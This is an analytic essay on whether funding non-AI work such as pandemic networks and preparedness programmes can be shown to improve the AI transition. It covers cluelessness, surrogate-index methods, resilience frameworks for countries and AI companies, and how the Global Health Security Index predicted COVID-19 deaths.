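Non-AI work has an advantage over most longtermist projects because it gets regular feedback on its direct aim. The people who run a disease surveillance network, for example, can learn from every outbreak. But those lessons may be useless in any other emergency, so the feedback objection still mostly applies to the last step of the claim, that the work improves the AI transition.

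### One transition and no control group

Researchers could compare teenagers who visited a prison with similar teenagers who did not, but there will be only one AI transition. Nobody can rerun it without the pandemic network to see whether it goes worse. Claims about extinction are even harder to test because, as *A Case Against Strong Longtermism* points out, a species goes extinct only once, and afterwards nobody is left to study the data.

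Taken literally, this objection would rule out most of what people believe about the past. Courts convict poisoners even though they can't repeat the evening without the poison. Historians use evidence to argue about causes even though they can't repeat the summer of 1914 without the assassination in Sarajevo. Even a medical trial has to compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who didn't, because it can't show what would have happened to the same patient without the drug.

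A court can reach a verdict because most steps in the prosecution's case resemble things that have happened many times before. In a trial for arsenic poisoning, toxicologists know from many other deaths what arsenic does to a body. A shop's records can show that the accused bought some, and a doctor can rule out other illnesses. Historians asking whether a treaty prevented a war have far fewer similar cases to draw on.

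Thorstad discusses a project that comes closer to the poisoning case, although its benefit is also in the future. In the 1990s the US Congress began funding the Space Guard Survey, which looks for asteroids that could hit the Earth. For about $70 million, the survey has mapped roughly 95 per cent of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across. An asteroid of that size hits the Earth about once in 600,000 years, so nobody can compare what happens with and without the survey. But astronomers can calculate orbits, and scientists can study past impacts. Thorstad, who is sceptical of most longtermist claims, accepts that the case for this project may hold up. Even so, to work through the longtermist's argument, he has to assume a probability that such an impact would cause extinction, and he uses one in a million.

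The early steps of a claim for non-AI work also have many precedents. Governments have set up and closed many agencies, and officials have often moved between fields. The last step, in which better institutions make an AI catastrophe less likely, has no such precedents.

The Rethink Priorities team gives a reason to think the record may grow. If the transition consists of many events in different countries, some governments will face an AI emergency with a pandemic network and others without one. Evaluators could then compare the two groups, as long as they allowed for the possibility that better-run governments may be more likely to join networks. The team recalls that in 1951 Bertrand Russell predicted that, unless something quite unforeseeable happened, by the end of the century human life would end, civilisation would collapse into barbarism, or a single government would control all the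 major weapons. None of these happened, and conventional weapons, diplomacy and international agreements stayed important after the atomic bomb. One failed prediction about nuclear weapons is weak evidence about AI, but it shows that a careful thinker can mistake a long and uneven change for a single turning point.

Evaluators can also observe part of the counterfactual. Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that an action makes a lasting difference only if the old state of affairs would have lasted without it. If legislators would quickly build the same capacity once AI frightened them, as they created NASA after Sputnik, then ten years of earlier work might bring it forward by only a few months. Evaluators can look for signs of this in countries that received no help. In the invented survey, 24 of the 40 countries without a grant had set up a response team anyway.

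Evaluators can't judge the work by how the transition turns out. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a programme lowers the chance of catastrophe from 10 to 9 per cent and that it does nothing. If the transition passes without a catastrophe, the likelihood ratio is 0.91 divided by 0.90, or about 1.01, and her belief in the programme should rise from 50 to 50.3 per cent. If there is a catastrophe and she survives it, her belief should fall to 47.4 per cent. Both changes are too small for supporters to cite a peaceful transition as proof that the programme worked, or for critics to cite a disaster as proof that it didn't.

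### Whether the work helps or harms

So far the critics have mostly doubted that anyone can show how much non-AI work helps, but philosophers who write about "cluelessness" doubt that anyone can know whether an action helps at all. In 2000 James Lenman argued that even ordinary actions have vast consequences that nobody can foresee, partly because they change which people will be born. A driver who stops to let somebody cross may delay a couple's meeting by a minute, so that they later have a different child, whose descendants affect the world indefinitely.

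Thorstad replies that changing who will exist need not change how good the future is. In 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished this simple cluelessness from a more troubling, complex kind. When the driver stops, there is no reason to think the unforeseen effects are more likely to be good than bad, so it seems reasonable to ignore them. In complex cluelessness, people have reasons to expect both good and bad effects but no principled way to weigh them, so they can't assume the effects cancel out.

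According to recent work on unawareness, the effects that matter most may also be ones nobody has thought of. Greaves and MacAskill themselves give the example of people in the Middle Ages who want to improve the distant future. Those people probably wouldn't have considered the benefits of science, and might have supported spreading Christianity by force. Greaves and MacAskill reply that failing to think of a possibility is much like lacking any other information, and that people still have to choose and can do so rationally based on what they know. Critics answer that people would then have to assign some value to all the possibilities nobody has imagined, and that any such value would be arbitrary.

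The Rethink Priorities team offers a more practical reply. If somebody has no idea whether AI will help or hinder their cause, the possibilities can cancel out, and their present plan remains the best bet. This works for what Greaves calls simple cluelessness, but many claims for non-AI work involve complex cluelessness. A pandemic network might help governments agree on limits for AI, or it might make them so confident in their defences that they allow companies to release more dangerous models. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has evidence about which would be larger. Even the search for asteroids could do harm, because research on deflecting an asteroid away from the Earth could also help somebody steer one towards an enemy.

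How far these arguments carry over depends partly on the time involved. Tarsney treats the far future as beginning 1,000 years from now, while many advocates of non-AI work expect the AI transition within 15 years. There is at least some evidence about how well people predict over that shorter period. In a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions declined towards chance about five years out. Tarsney points out that the experts still did significantly better than chance, though Tetlock himself drew a gloomy conclusion. So claims about a catastrophe in the next 15 years concern a period in which forecasts are poor but not worthless. The cluelessness argument still applies in full if a funder also wants to know whether the transition will be good for everyone who lives in later centuries.

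Some people who work on AI risk take the problem very seriously. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* quotes Karnofsky, who tends to think the odds that this kind of work does more good than harm are "worse than 51/49", meaning barely better than even. He still considers AI safety a great cause. The essay also reports that Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 for similar reasons.

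Karnofsky made an exception for people who want a smaller but reliably positive effect. He said they should perhaps work on farm animal welfare or global poverty. Non-AI work can be reliably good because its supporters usually aim at something limited and immediate, such as fewer sick children or larger cages. When they add that the work improves the AI transition, they claim an effect on the scale that made Karnofsky unsure whether the result would be good or bad.

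Testing can help with harms that somebody has thought of. A funder could ask every charity to name the most likely way its work would make the transition worse, and what evidence would show this happening. If a charity helps governments issue permits faster, for example, an evaluator can check whether data centres benefit more than housing does. The critics are right that no test can look for a harm nobody has imagined. But keeping the money or spending it on something else also has effects nobody has imagined. The objection is therefore a good reason to be less confident in any claimed AI benefit, but it doesn't help a funder choose a better use for the money.

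### The same objections to direct AI work

The Rethink Priorities team applies several of these objections to work aimed directly at AI and concludes that such work "doesn't win by default". If AI will change the world so unpredictably that plans for non-AI work become useless, many plans for AI safety will become useless too. An AI project may shift the chance of a better outcome by only a fraction of a percentage point, and people may be wrong about which outcome is better. Some safety work may bring transformative AI closer, which would do harm if that AI is dangerous.

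*Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, written for people in AI safety, supports the team on this point. Its examples of hidden failure all come from that field. Researchers may choose a problem barely related to the main danger, or produce an ingenious method that doesn't help. A business that sells something useless soon loses its customers, but a safety project gets no comparable signal. The essay adds that the field hasn't agreed on what would make AI safe enough, so researchers can't be sure what to measure.

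Direct AI work also lacks a control group, and the irrefutability objection was aimed at longtermist estimates of this kind. But a team that tests AI models can try a safeguard on a real model today and see whether it fails. Its work also needs little or no transfer, because it is already about AI. If the outbreak-response grant had a *t* of 0.9 instead of 0.2 and nothing else changed, its estimated effect would rise from 3 to 13.5 in 10,000. However, a safety team that works closely with AI developers is more likely than a charity that trains epidemiologists to speed up AI development by accident, so direct work may carry a greater risk of harm.

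The fact that AI safety has the same weakness doesn't show that a pandemic network helps with AI. The Rethink Priorities team mainly wanted to stop funders from dismissing whole causes, and the comparison is enough for that. It also gives cautious funders a reason to prefer projects with predictable benefits in the next few years. Such a funder might well pay for the network, but for its ability to catch outbreaks rather than for any effect on AI.

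## Measuring capacity and resilience before a shock

A funder has to decide whether to support a pandemic network before any AI emergency has tested it. Until then, the funder can measure only things that already exist, such as a country's trained staff or its score on a preparedness index. These measures are proxies, which stand in for an outcome nobody can observe yet. Doctors and economists have relied on proxies for decades and have worked out when to trust them.

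### Two conditions

Cancer researchers want to know whether a drug helps patients live longer, but finding out may take years, so they often measure the size of the tumour instead. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition for such a proxy. Among patients whose tumours end up the same size, those who took the drug must have the same prospects as those who didn't. In symbols, the treatment W and the final outcome Y must be independent once we know the proxy S and X, which is whatever the researchers knew about the patient beforehand.

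For this to hold, the treatment must affect the outcome only through the proxy, and no hidden cause can affect both the proxy and the outcome. Suppose younger patients had smaller tumours and also lived longer for other reasons. If the researchers had not recorded age, tumour size would look like a better guide to the drug's effect on survival than it is.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, add a condition that researchers rarely state. They call it comparability, and it requires the relation between proxy and outcome to be the same where researchers use it as where they learned it. Their method combines several proxies into one prediction of the final outcome, the surrogate index, and needs two data sets. In their example, one comes from an experiment that measures how smaller classes change pupils' mathematics and reading scores, and the other is a separate set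 of records that links both scores to finishing high school. Suppose smaller classes raise mathematics scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. Suppose the records link each extra point in mathematics to a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading to a rate 1 percentage point higher. The estimated effect on graduation is then 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, or 4 percentage points.

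Athey and colleagues tried the method on a California job training experiment that had followed people for nine years. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and learned the relation between early and late employment from three other sites. Employment in the first 18 months was enough to estimate Riverside's long-term results closely.

Kallus and Mao (2020) are less confident. In *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, they write that strong conditions of this kind "almost always fail in practice". *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* applied the surrogate index to nine long-running trials in development economics and compared its estimates with the real results. The index underestimated positive effects by a small amount, 0.05 standard deviations on average, probably partly because the researchers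 had no measure of some of the ways the programmes helped. There were signs that the error was smaller for simple programmes, so it may be larger for one as complex as civil service reform.

These checks were possible because the final outcomes had already happened. When one dataset contains the treatment and the proxy, and another contains the proxy and the outcome, Athey and colleagues write that Prentice's condition has "no testable implications". For the AI transition, there isn't even a second dataset relating countries' preparedness scores to the harm they suffered in a series of AI emergencies. Analysts have to estimate that relation from data on floods, epidemics or ordinary cyberattacks and assume that it also holds for AI emergencies.

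### A proxy that misled doctors

In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and doctors prescribed them widely because they believed the drugs saved lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, against a placebo. The investigators first gave patients a drug and enrolled only those whose extra beats it suppressed, so every patient in the trial had already improved on the proxy. In the main results, published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5 per cent).

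The doctors were right that extra beats went with a higher risk of death, but they wrongly inferred that a drug that removed the beats would also remove the risk. The drugs could themselves trigger fatal heart rhythms, a danger that counting extra beats did not reveal. Prentice's condition failed because patients with equally few extra beats had different risks of death depending on whether they had taken a drug.

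In the surrogate paradox, a proxy improves but the outcome it stands for gets worse. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a milder version, in which people use a service more in the short term but fewer stay with it in the long term.

### A preparedness score, worked through

Suppose a programme trains emergency officials and raises a country's preparedness score from 55 to 60 out of 100. In past shocks, each extra point was associated with 2 per cent less harm. The simplest estimate is therefore that the programme will reduce harm from the next shock by about 10 per cent (5 × 2). In the four-factor formula, the charity had to make up *b*, the benefit of using the new capacity. This method replaces the invented figure with one based on past disasters, which is an improvement if the conditions hold.

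Prentice's condition requires a country that the programme brought to 60 to fare as well as a similar country that reached 60 without help. But suppose the government earned four of the five points by writing the response plans that the index requires, and never rehearsed them or bought the supplies they mention. Only one point then reflects any new ability to respond, and the estimate falls to 2 per cent. This is a real possibility, because writing a plan usually costs less than building a warehouse, and a charity whose funders judge it by the score has every reason to pursue the points that cost least.

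Hidden causes can also inflate the estimate of 2 per cent per point. Rich countries tend to have high scores, but they also have sturdier buildings and healthier people, which would limit the harm whatever their score. If wealth accounts for half of the relation, each point reduces harm by only 1 per cent, and the programme reduces it by 5 per cent.

Comparability fails if AI shocks differ from past ones. If preparedness does a quarter as much against an AI-assisted cyberattack as it did against floods and epidemics, the estimate is 2.5 per cent. Even experience with earlier cyberattacks may be a poor guide. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) reports that new AI models have abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent. Any figure for how well updating software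 promptly protects a country comes mostly from years when defenders had far fewer flaws to fix.

| What is true (all invented) | Points that count | Less harm per point | Estimated reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conditions hold | 5 | 2% | 10% |
| Four points are paperwork | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Wealth explains half of the relation | 5 | 1% | 5% |
| Preparedness does less against AI shocks | 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
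| Four points are paperwork, and preparedness does less against AI shocks | 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The country scores 60 in every row, so a funder can't use the score to determine which row is true. Evaluators can rule out some rows with other evidence. They can check whether preparations exist only on paper by inspecting the warehouse or running an unannounced exercise, and they can reduce the distortion from wealth by comparing equally rich countries. But they can't measure how much preparedness helps against AI shocks until some have happened. Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a "library" that records which proxies have predicted which long-term outcomes, and analysts could start a similar one with the first AI emergencies.

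The estimate can also be too low if the index leaves out some of the training's benefits. For example, officials from the health and interior ministries might get to know one another during the training and work together better in a crisis. Omissions like this probably contributed to the underestimates in the nine development trials.

### A framework for scoring countries

No established index measures how ready a country is for AI shocks. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to build one, motivated by a gap in how AI companies assess risk. Companies test what their models can do, but the damage also depends on where people use them. For example, a model that can help hackers is more dangerous in a country whose hospitals run old, unprotected software.

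Researchers who study natural disasters also often have to judge a community's resilience before a disaster happens. Gandhi and colleagues adopted their two-step procedure. The analyst first defines the qualities that should affect the outcome, such as a country's ability to recover. These can't be observed directly, so the analyst then chooses measurable indicators for them. Gandhi and colleagues define three qualities and suggest indicators for two kinds of threat.

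| Quality | Meaning | Sample indicators for cyberattacks | Sample indicators for biological and chemical attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make harm more likely | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Hospital beds per person; infant mortality; presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding and recovering straight after a shock | Incident response; number of security professionals; speed of software updates | Emergency plans; stockpiles of medicines; trained first responders |
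| Adaptive capacity | Policies that lower the risk over the medium and long term | Training of future specialists; security standards; public knowledge of AI | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; sharing of information on threats |

Their measures of adaptive capacity draw on those in Bernardi and colleagues' chain from an AI capability to its consequences. Some indicators of vulnerability apply to both threats, including national income, tax revenue as a share of the economy and the impartiality of the public service.

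Non-AI work already aims to improve many of the indicators on this list. A charity that improves tax collection or trains epidemiologists could point to an indicator and name the threat it relates to, which is more precise than claiming to make society stronger. But the charity can't cite the framework as proof that its work reduces harm from AI, because an indicator's place on the list is only a hypothesis, and quite possibly the same one the charity started with. Gandhi and colleagues call their selection indicative and ask future researchers to set out the grounds for each choice. Choosing well also requires better evidence of how AI causes harm in practice.

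The list also leaves out loss of control, the threat that many people in AI safety fear most, in which people can no longer direct or stop an advanced AI system. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it but judged that the definitions needed to assess it were still underdeveloped. It is unclear what a country would count to show that it is ready. A high score for the two threats on the list therefore can't support a claim about AI catastrophe in general.

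Vulnerability, as Gandhi and colleagues define it, is also hard to measure separately from coping capacity because the two overlap. A shortage of hospital beds, for example, both exposes a population to harm and slows its response. To separate them, Gandhi and colleagues considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response. They found this definition more precise but decided it would be difficult to put into practice.

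That is a reasonable choice for people who have to fill in a table, because countries respond to epidemics and researchers can't observe what would have happened otherwise. But without an estimate of the harm that would occur if nobody responded, the framework can describe a country's condition and can't show how much harm any improvement would prevent.

### The trial on Australia

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, whose AI policy they knew well and where they expected to find plenty of public data. The figures they gathered often support different conclusions.

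An advocate could make Australia look well or badly prepared by choosing which measures to cite. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technology, put Australia in the top tier of its cybersecurity index in 2024, but only 15 per cent of Australian government bodies met the security practices required of them that year. In health, Australia came fifth in the world for healthcare capacity in the Global Health Security Index, which rates countries' readiness for outbreaks. Yet it had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, against an average of 4.6 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

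Real progress can also leave some indicators unchanged. Australia received full marks for its epidemiology workforce, a score that requires at least one trained field epidemiologist for every 200,000 people, or roughly 135 in a country of about 27 million. If a charity trained another 135, Australia's score would stay the same.

Other indicators are hard to interpret. About 30 per cent of Australian businesses with ten or more employees had experienced a cyberattack, compared with an OECD average of just under 20 per cent. Australian firms may be easier targets, or they may notice more attacks. To gauge the supply of security professionals, Gandhi and colleagues counted the 1.8 million Australian developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Most of them presumably do something other than security.

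For many indicators the researchers struggled to find recent data, and they found no cybersecurity index that published its component scores in a useful form. Evidence on training for biological and chemical attacks was especially thin. A 2019 source reported that the defence force's health command had run no such course since 2012. Two of six Queensland hospitals surveyed had held such training in the previous year. Six hospitals can't represent a country, but training records are closer to a measure of what staff could do in an attack than a count of written plans is.

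Gandhi and colleagues concluded that Australia may have room to improve its medical stockpiles and supply chains, its screening of purchases that could be used in a chemical or biological attack, and its training for such attacks. They also pointed to weak cybersecurity practice across government and gaps in the cybersecurity workforce. Each suggestion is specific enough to check whether the government acts on it.

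They could not say whether Australia is resilient enough because they had no baseline. They had not defined an ideal country or collected the same data for other countries. Many of their sources were rankings, which compare countries without showing whether any of them is safe. For example, Australia ranked second in the world for its oversight of research that could be misused, with a score of 50 per cent, but did not require screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

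Gandhi and colleagues did not combine the indicators into a total score either. They would have had to decide how much weight to give each one, such as hospital beds relative to cybersecurity courses, and there is little data on past AI shocks to base those weights on. So nobody can yet use this framework to do the calculation in the invented example, because it has no total score that a programme could raise by five points and no estimate of the harm that each point prevents.

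### Scoring companies

*Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, August 2026) adapts the framework to companies that offer AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Simons and colleagues ask how a company's own decisions change society, which Gandhi and colleagues had treated as the setting in which the company releases its products.

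Of the 16 indicators, those for vulnerability include how widely a company's AI agents are used and how much the agents may do without human approval. Those for coping capacity include whether customers can stop an agent quickly and whether the company repairs the damage an agent causes. Eight indicators concern adaptive capacity, including tests by outsiders and public reports of incidents.

A trial search of 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords yielded 142 relevant passages. Coverage was best where resilience overlaps with product strategy, as in security products and controls on an agent's identity. It was weaker on firm commitments that might cost money, such as compensating people harmed by an agent or stopping the use of agents above a fixed level of risk.

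The paperwork problem affects this trial even more than the one on Australia, because this trial measures only paperwork. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify whether Microsoft does what its documents describe, and that a practice missing from the documents may still exist. A company could also improve its profile by publishing more. They argue that a practice the company never mentions is less likely to be in place than one it describes, which is plausible but gives only weak evidence.

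Simons and colleagues also propose a study that would address the framework's main weakness. Researchers could use databases of AI incidents to check whether companies that cover more of the indicators have fewer or less severe incidents. This would begin to show how much difference a point on the framework makes to incidents. The study would have to account for hidden causes, since careful companies may both write better documents and build safer products. It would also have to account for differences in reporting, because a company that discloses its failures honestly would appear to have more of them.

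### Measures that nobody has tested against AI

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call current efforts to build resilience against AI "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools that detect AI-generated content are at an early stage. There is little concrete evidence of how well most measures work against AI.

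Bengio and colleagues list DNA order screening, contact tracing, vaccine stockpiles and stronger international agreements as measures against biological attacks, drawing on experience with risks that did not involve AI. Supporters of biosecurity work can fairly say that they have been building these measures for years. But the evidence for the measures comes from other shocks, so anyone who uses it to predict a benefit for the AI transition still has to assume that those shocks are comparable to ones involving AI.

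An untested measure may still work. Bengio and colleagues cite research on disasters, health and climate that suggests building resilience can reduce vulnerability to technological failures and speed up recovery. This gives a funder some reason to expect a benefit, but no basis for estimating its size.

They also give an example of how adding up separate indicators can mislead. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports resumed operations fairly quickly, but flights remained delayed because road and rail disruption kept airline staff from getting to work. An assessor who scored the airports alone would have rated their recovery highly. Similarly, a country with a full stockpile of vaccines and a good emergency plan could lose much of the benefit of both if an attack shut down the computers that organise deliveries.

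Better evidence depends partly on someone funding it. The benefits of resilience are spread across society, so each company or agency has reason to spend less on it than society as a whole would want. Incident data may improve as AI developers that signed the European Union's code of practice, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, fulfill their commitment to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. When Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026, it was too early to judge what the code had achieved. Until such records accumulate, the closest available test is a different kind of shock that struck many countries soon after analysts had scored their preparedness.

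## A preparedness index meets a pandemic

In October 2019, about when the virus that causes COVID-19 began to circulate, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. They had spent more than two years scoring 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their readiness for an outbreak. Analysts used public documents to answer 140 questions about each country in six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting and reporting them, responding quickly, treating the sick, complying with international norms, and the "risk environment", which includes political stability, inequality and how well the government works.

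The average score was 40.2. The United States came first with 83.5, followed by the United Kingdom with 77.9, and Equatorial Guinea came last with 16.2.

There was some reason to trust the scores. *The Global Health Security Index*, a briefing by Boyd, Baker and Wilson on a study they published in December 2025, describes their earlier check of the index against pre-pandemic data. Each extra 10 points on the index was associated with a 4.8 per cent lower share of deaths from communicable diseases. Anyone who believed in the index would have predicted that countries with higher scores would lose fewer people to COVID-19.

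### The first results

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, tested that prediction and whether countries with higher scores found their first case sooner. By 20 February 2020, 26 countries had reported cases imported from China. The highest-scoring countries typically found their first case 26 days after the end of December, compared with 30 days for the middle group and 27 days for the lowest group, which contained only two countries. The number of travellers arriving from infected Chinese cities explained most of the differences, and the index added very little to the explanation.

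The result for deaths looked worse. By 1 July 2020, countries with higher scores tended to have reported more COVID-19 deaths per million people (a correlation of +0.31, on a scale from −1 to +1). When Haider and colleagues adjusted for other differences between countries, the score no longer predicted deaths, but each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10 per cent higher.

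Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, lists six early analyses, dated between March and October 2020, that all found the opposite of the expected relationship between preparedness scores and pandemic outcomes. He thought these analyses were premature because the pandemic was still spreading. To show why, he repeated the same simple calculation at four dates for 20 countries (the larger members of the European Union and the United Kingdom).

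| Date | Correlation between score and reported COVID-19 deaths per person |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

The preparedness scores had not changed, but the virus had spread east. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020, and a year later they were among the five with the highest. Goldschmidt compares the early studies to judging castles by their defences when invaders have attacked only some of them.

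With only twenty countries, the margin of error around +0.52 runs from about +0.10 to +0.78 by the usual formula, and the one around −0.55 runs from about −0.80 to −0.14. The change of direction is probably real, but the exact numbers mean little. Goldschmidt also found that national income per person predicted excess deaths in July 2021 as well as the index did, with a correlation of −0.71 against −0.69, so a funder could have used income instead of the index's 140 questions.

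### Counting the dead

Reported deaths depend on who gets tested and who fills in death certificates, so a country with good laboratories may look worse because it records more of its pandemic deaths. Most later researchers therefore used excess deaths, the number of people who died minus the number who would have died in normal years.

They also had to correct for age. Suppose COVID-19 kills 1,000 of every 100,000 people over 65 and 50 of every 100,000 younger people. At those rates, a rich country with a fifth of its people over 65 would have 240 deaths per 100,000 inhabitants, and a poor country with a twentieth over 65 would have about 98. If the rich country actually has 180 deaths per 100,000 and the poor one 150, the rich country has the higher death rate. But it has only three quarters of the deaths expected from its age structure, while the poor country has about one and a half times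 as many as expected.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index*, calculated this ratio for 183 countries, using American death rates by age as the standard. They took estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME). The correlation with the index was +0.11 before the correction for age, too weak to distinguish from zero, and −0.39 after it. When they also allowed for national income, an extra five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, about 12 per cent of the world average of 1.79.

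A follow-up study, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024), shows how each correction changed the result. It counts days from each country's first reported case, which partly deals with Goldschmidt's point that the virus reached countries at different times. The table gives the difference in death rates associated with a 10 per cent higher score, among countries with similar incomes.

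| Deaths counted | After 100 days | After 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| Reported COVID-19 deaths | 3% more | 9% more |
| Estimated total, including unreported deaths | 7% fewer | 1% fewer |
| Estimated total, corrected for age | 16% fewer | 10% fewer |

Only the 16 per cent figure is clearly different from zero, and the 10 per cent figure is borderline. Still, the order of the figures indicates that missing deaths and age both made well-prepared countries look worse than they were, and that after 300 days correcting for only one of them would not have been enough.

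The estimates of unreported deaths are also the weakest part of the argument. By IHME's estimates, rich countries reported about 75 per cent of their COVID-19 deaths, and countries in sub-Saharan Africa about 9 per cent. Hardly any countries in sub-Saharan Africa counted deaths from all causes, so the estimates for the region come from statistical models. When Ledesma and colleagues repeated their 2023 analysis with estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) and *The Economist*, the relation between the index and deaths disappeared. For countries that scored below 40, IHME's figures were generally two to three times the WHO's.

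Ledesma and colleagues give a reason to prefer the higher figures. The other two sets of estimates track officially reported deaths more closely, and a study that tested bodies in Zambia found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the official count. This is a fair argument that poor countries missed many deaths, but it doesn't show that IHME's model estimated each country's deaths correctly. The model fills gaps using other facts about a country. If those facts are correlated with a low preparedness score, some of the relation may come from the model itself.

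Even researchers who used IHME's figures disagreed. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) examined 177 countries up to September 2021, correcting for age and unreported deaths. They found that preparedness indices were "not meaningfully associated" with how many people caught the virus or what share of them died. Higher trust was associated with fewer infections. They estimate that, if the relation is causal, raising people's trust in one another to Denmark's level everywhere would have prevented about 40 per cent of infections.

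Bollyky and colleagues adjusted for many more factors than Ledesma and colleagues did, including altitude, population density, smoking and body weight. Adjusting for more factors removes more of the hidden causes that could produce a false relation, but it can also remove part of a real one, for example if well-prepared health systems also get more people to stop smoking. Neither team could tell from these data how much adjustment was right.

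### Islands, states and income groups

The result also depends on which places analysts compare. Boyd and colleagues compared 47 islands with 142 other countries and territories. Islands averaged 59 excess deaths per 100,000 people in 2020 and 2021, against 193 elsewhere, and their preparedness scores made no difference to their excess deaths. Many islands had poor health systems but could close their borders. Outside the islands, places with higher scores had fewer excess deaths, even after Boyd and colleagues allowed for income and corruption. Their estimates of excess deaths come from the Global Burden of Disease study, which IHME leads, so the doubt about missing deaths applies here too.

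Comparing American states leaves fewer differences in how officials record deaths. The states' preparedness scores come from two other indices, which cover only the United States. Keim and Lovallo (2021), in *Validity of the National Health Security Preparedness Index*, compared one of these indices with excess deaths in the first six months of the American epidemic and found that it was not a valid predictor.

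*State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) later tested both indices in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, using more complete data and dividing 2020 into three periods. In spring, states with higher scores on either index had more reported deaths, probably because the virus first hit the Northeast and Midwest, where many of the better-prepared states are. In summer, states with higher scores on one index had fewer excess deaths. This was the only one of the 12 tests (two indices, two ways of counting deaths and three periods) that clearly favoured preparedness. If the indices had no predictive value and the tests were independent, there would still be a 46 per cent chance that at least one of the 12 passed the usual threshold for significance.

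The most recent study, *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026), avoids modelled deaths by using only the 59 countries that had complete monthly death records and index scores. It measures excess deaths as a share of the deaths expected in each country, which partly corrects for age because an older population has more deaths in a normal year. Across all 59 countries, those with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when Jang and colleagues analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the relation weakened and was not statistically significant in most years.

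This can happen when two groups differ in both score and outcome. The advanced economies averaged 58 points, while the emerging economies averaged 47 and had more excess deaths. A line drawn through all the countries will slope downwards even if scores and deaths are unrelated within each group. Jang and colleagues conclude that the index works better as a marker of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries.

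Their study doesn't prove that the score makes no difference within a group. Splitting 59 countries in two leaves fewer in each comparison, with less variation in their scores, so a modest effect would be easy to miss. The sample also overrepresents richer countries, because those are the ones with complete records, and the study can't settle the argument about deaths in Africa.

### Corrections made after the result

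Defenders of the index can fairly say that the first studies used incomplete data and compared old populations with young ones. But they corrected for these problems after they knew the uncorrected result was embarrassing. An analyst could use reported deaths or any of three sets of excess-death estimates, stop at any of three dates, and decide separately whether to adjust for age, adjust for income, and include islands. These choices allow 96 possible analyses. Somebody who wanted the index to succeed, or to fail, would have a good chance of finding an analysis that showed it.

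This freedom makes a favourable result weaker evidence. Suppose a determined analyst has a 95 per cent chance of finding a favourable analysis if the index works, and a 60 per cent chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.6, so a funder who initially gave the index a 50 per cent chance of working should move only to 61 per cent. If the analyst had instead chosen a single test in October 2019, with a 70 per cent chance of success if the index works and a 5 per cent chance if it doesn't, the ratio would be 14 and the funder should move to 93 per cent. These percentages are invented, but the difference between the two cases doesn't depend on anybody being dishonest.

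The favourable 2023 study has eight authors, three of whom work at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index. The paper lists their employer, but its competing-interests statement reads "None declared". Its main analysis also used the 2021 edition of the index, which the producers revised after the pandemic had begun. None of this shows that the results are wrong. The team reported that the 2019 edition gave nearly identical results, and it published the unfavourable results it got with death estimates from the WHO and *The Economist*. However, its conclusion that the analysis "confirms the expected relationship" is strong wording for a relationship that appears with one set of death estimates and disappears with two others.

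The corrections don't all deserve the same trust. Popper's rule, that a good excuse leads to new predictions that could also fail, helps to tell them apart. The correction for age is the most trustworthy. Haider and colleagues had already found that age predicted deaths, in a study that went against the index, and doctors had plenty of other evidence that COVID-19 was far more dangerous for old people. These are reasons to allow for age in comparisons, whatever one thinks of the index.

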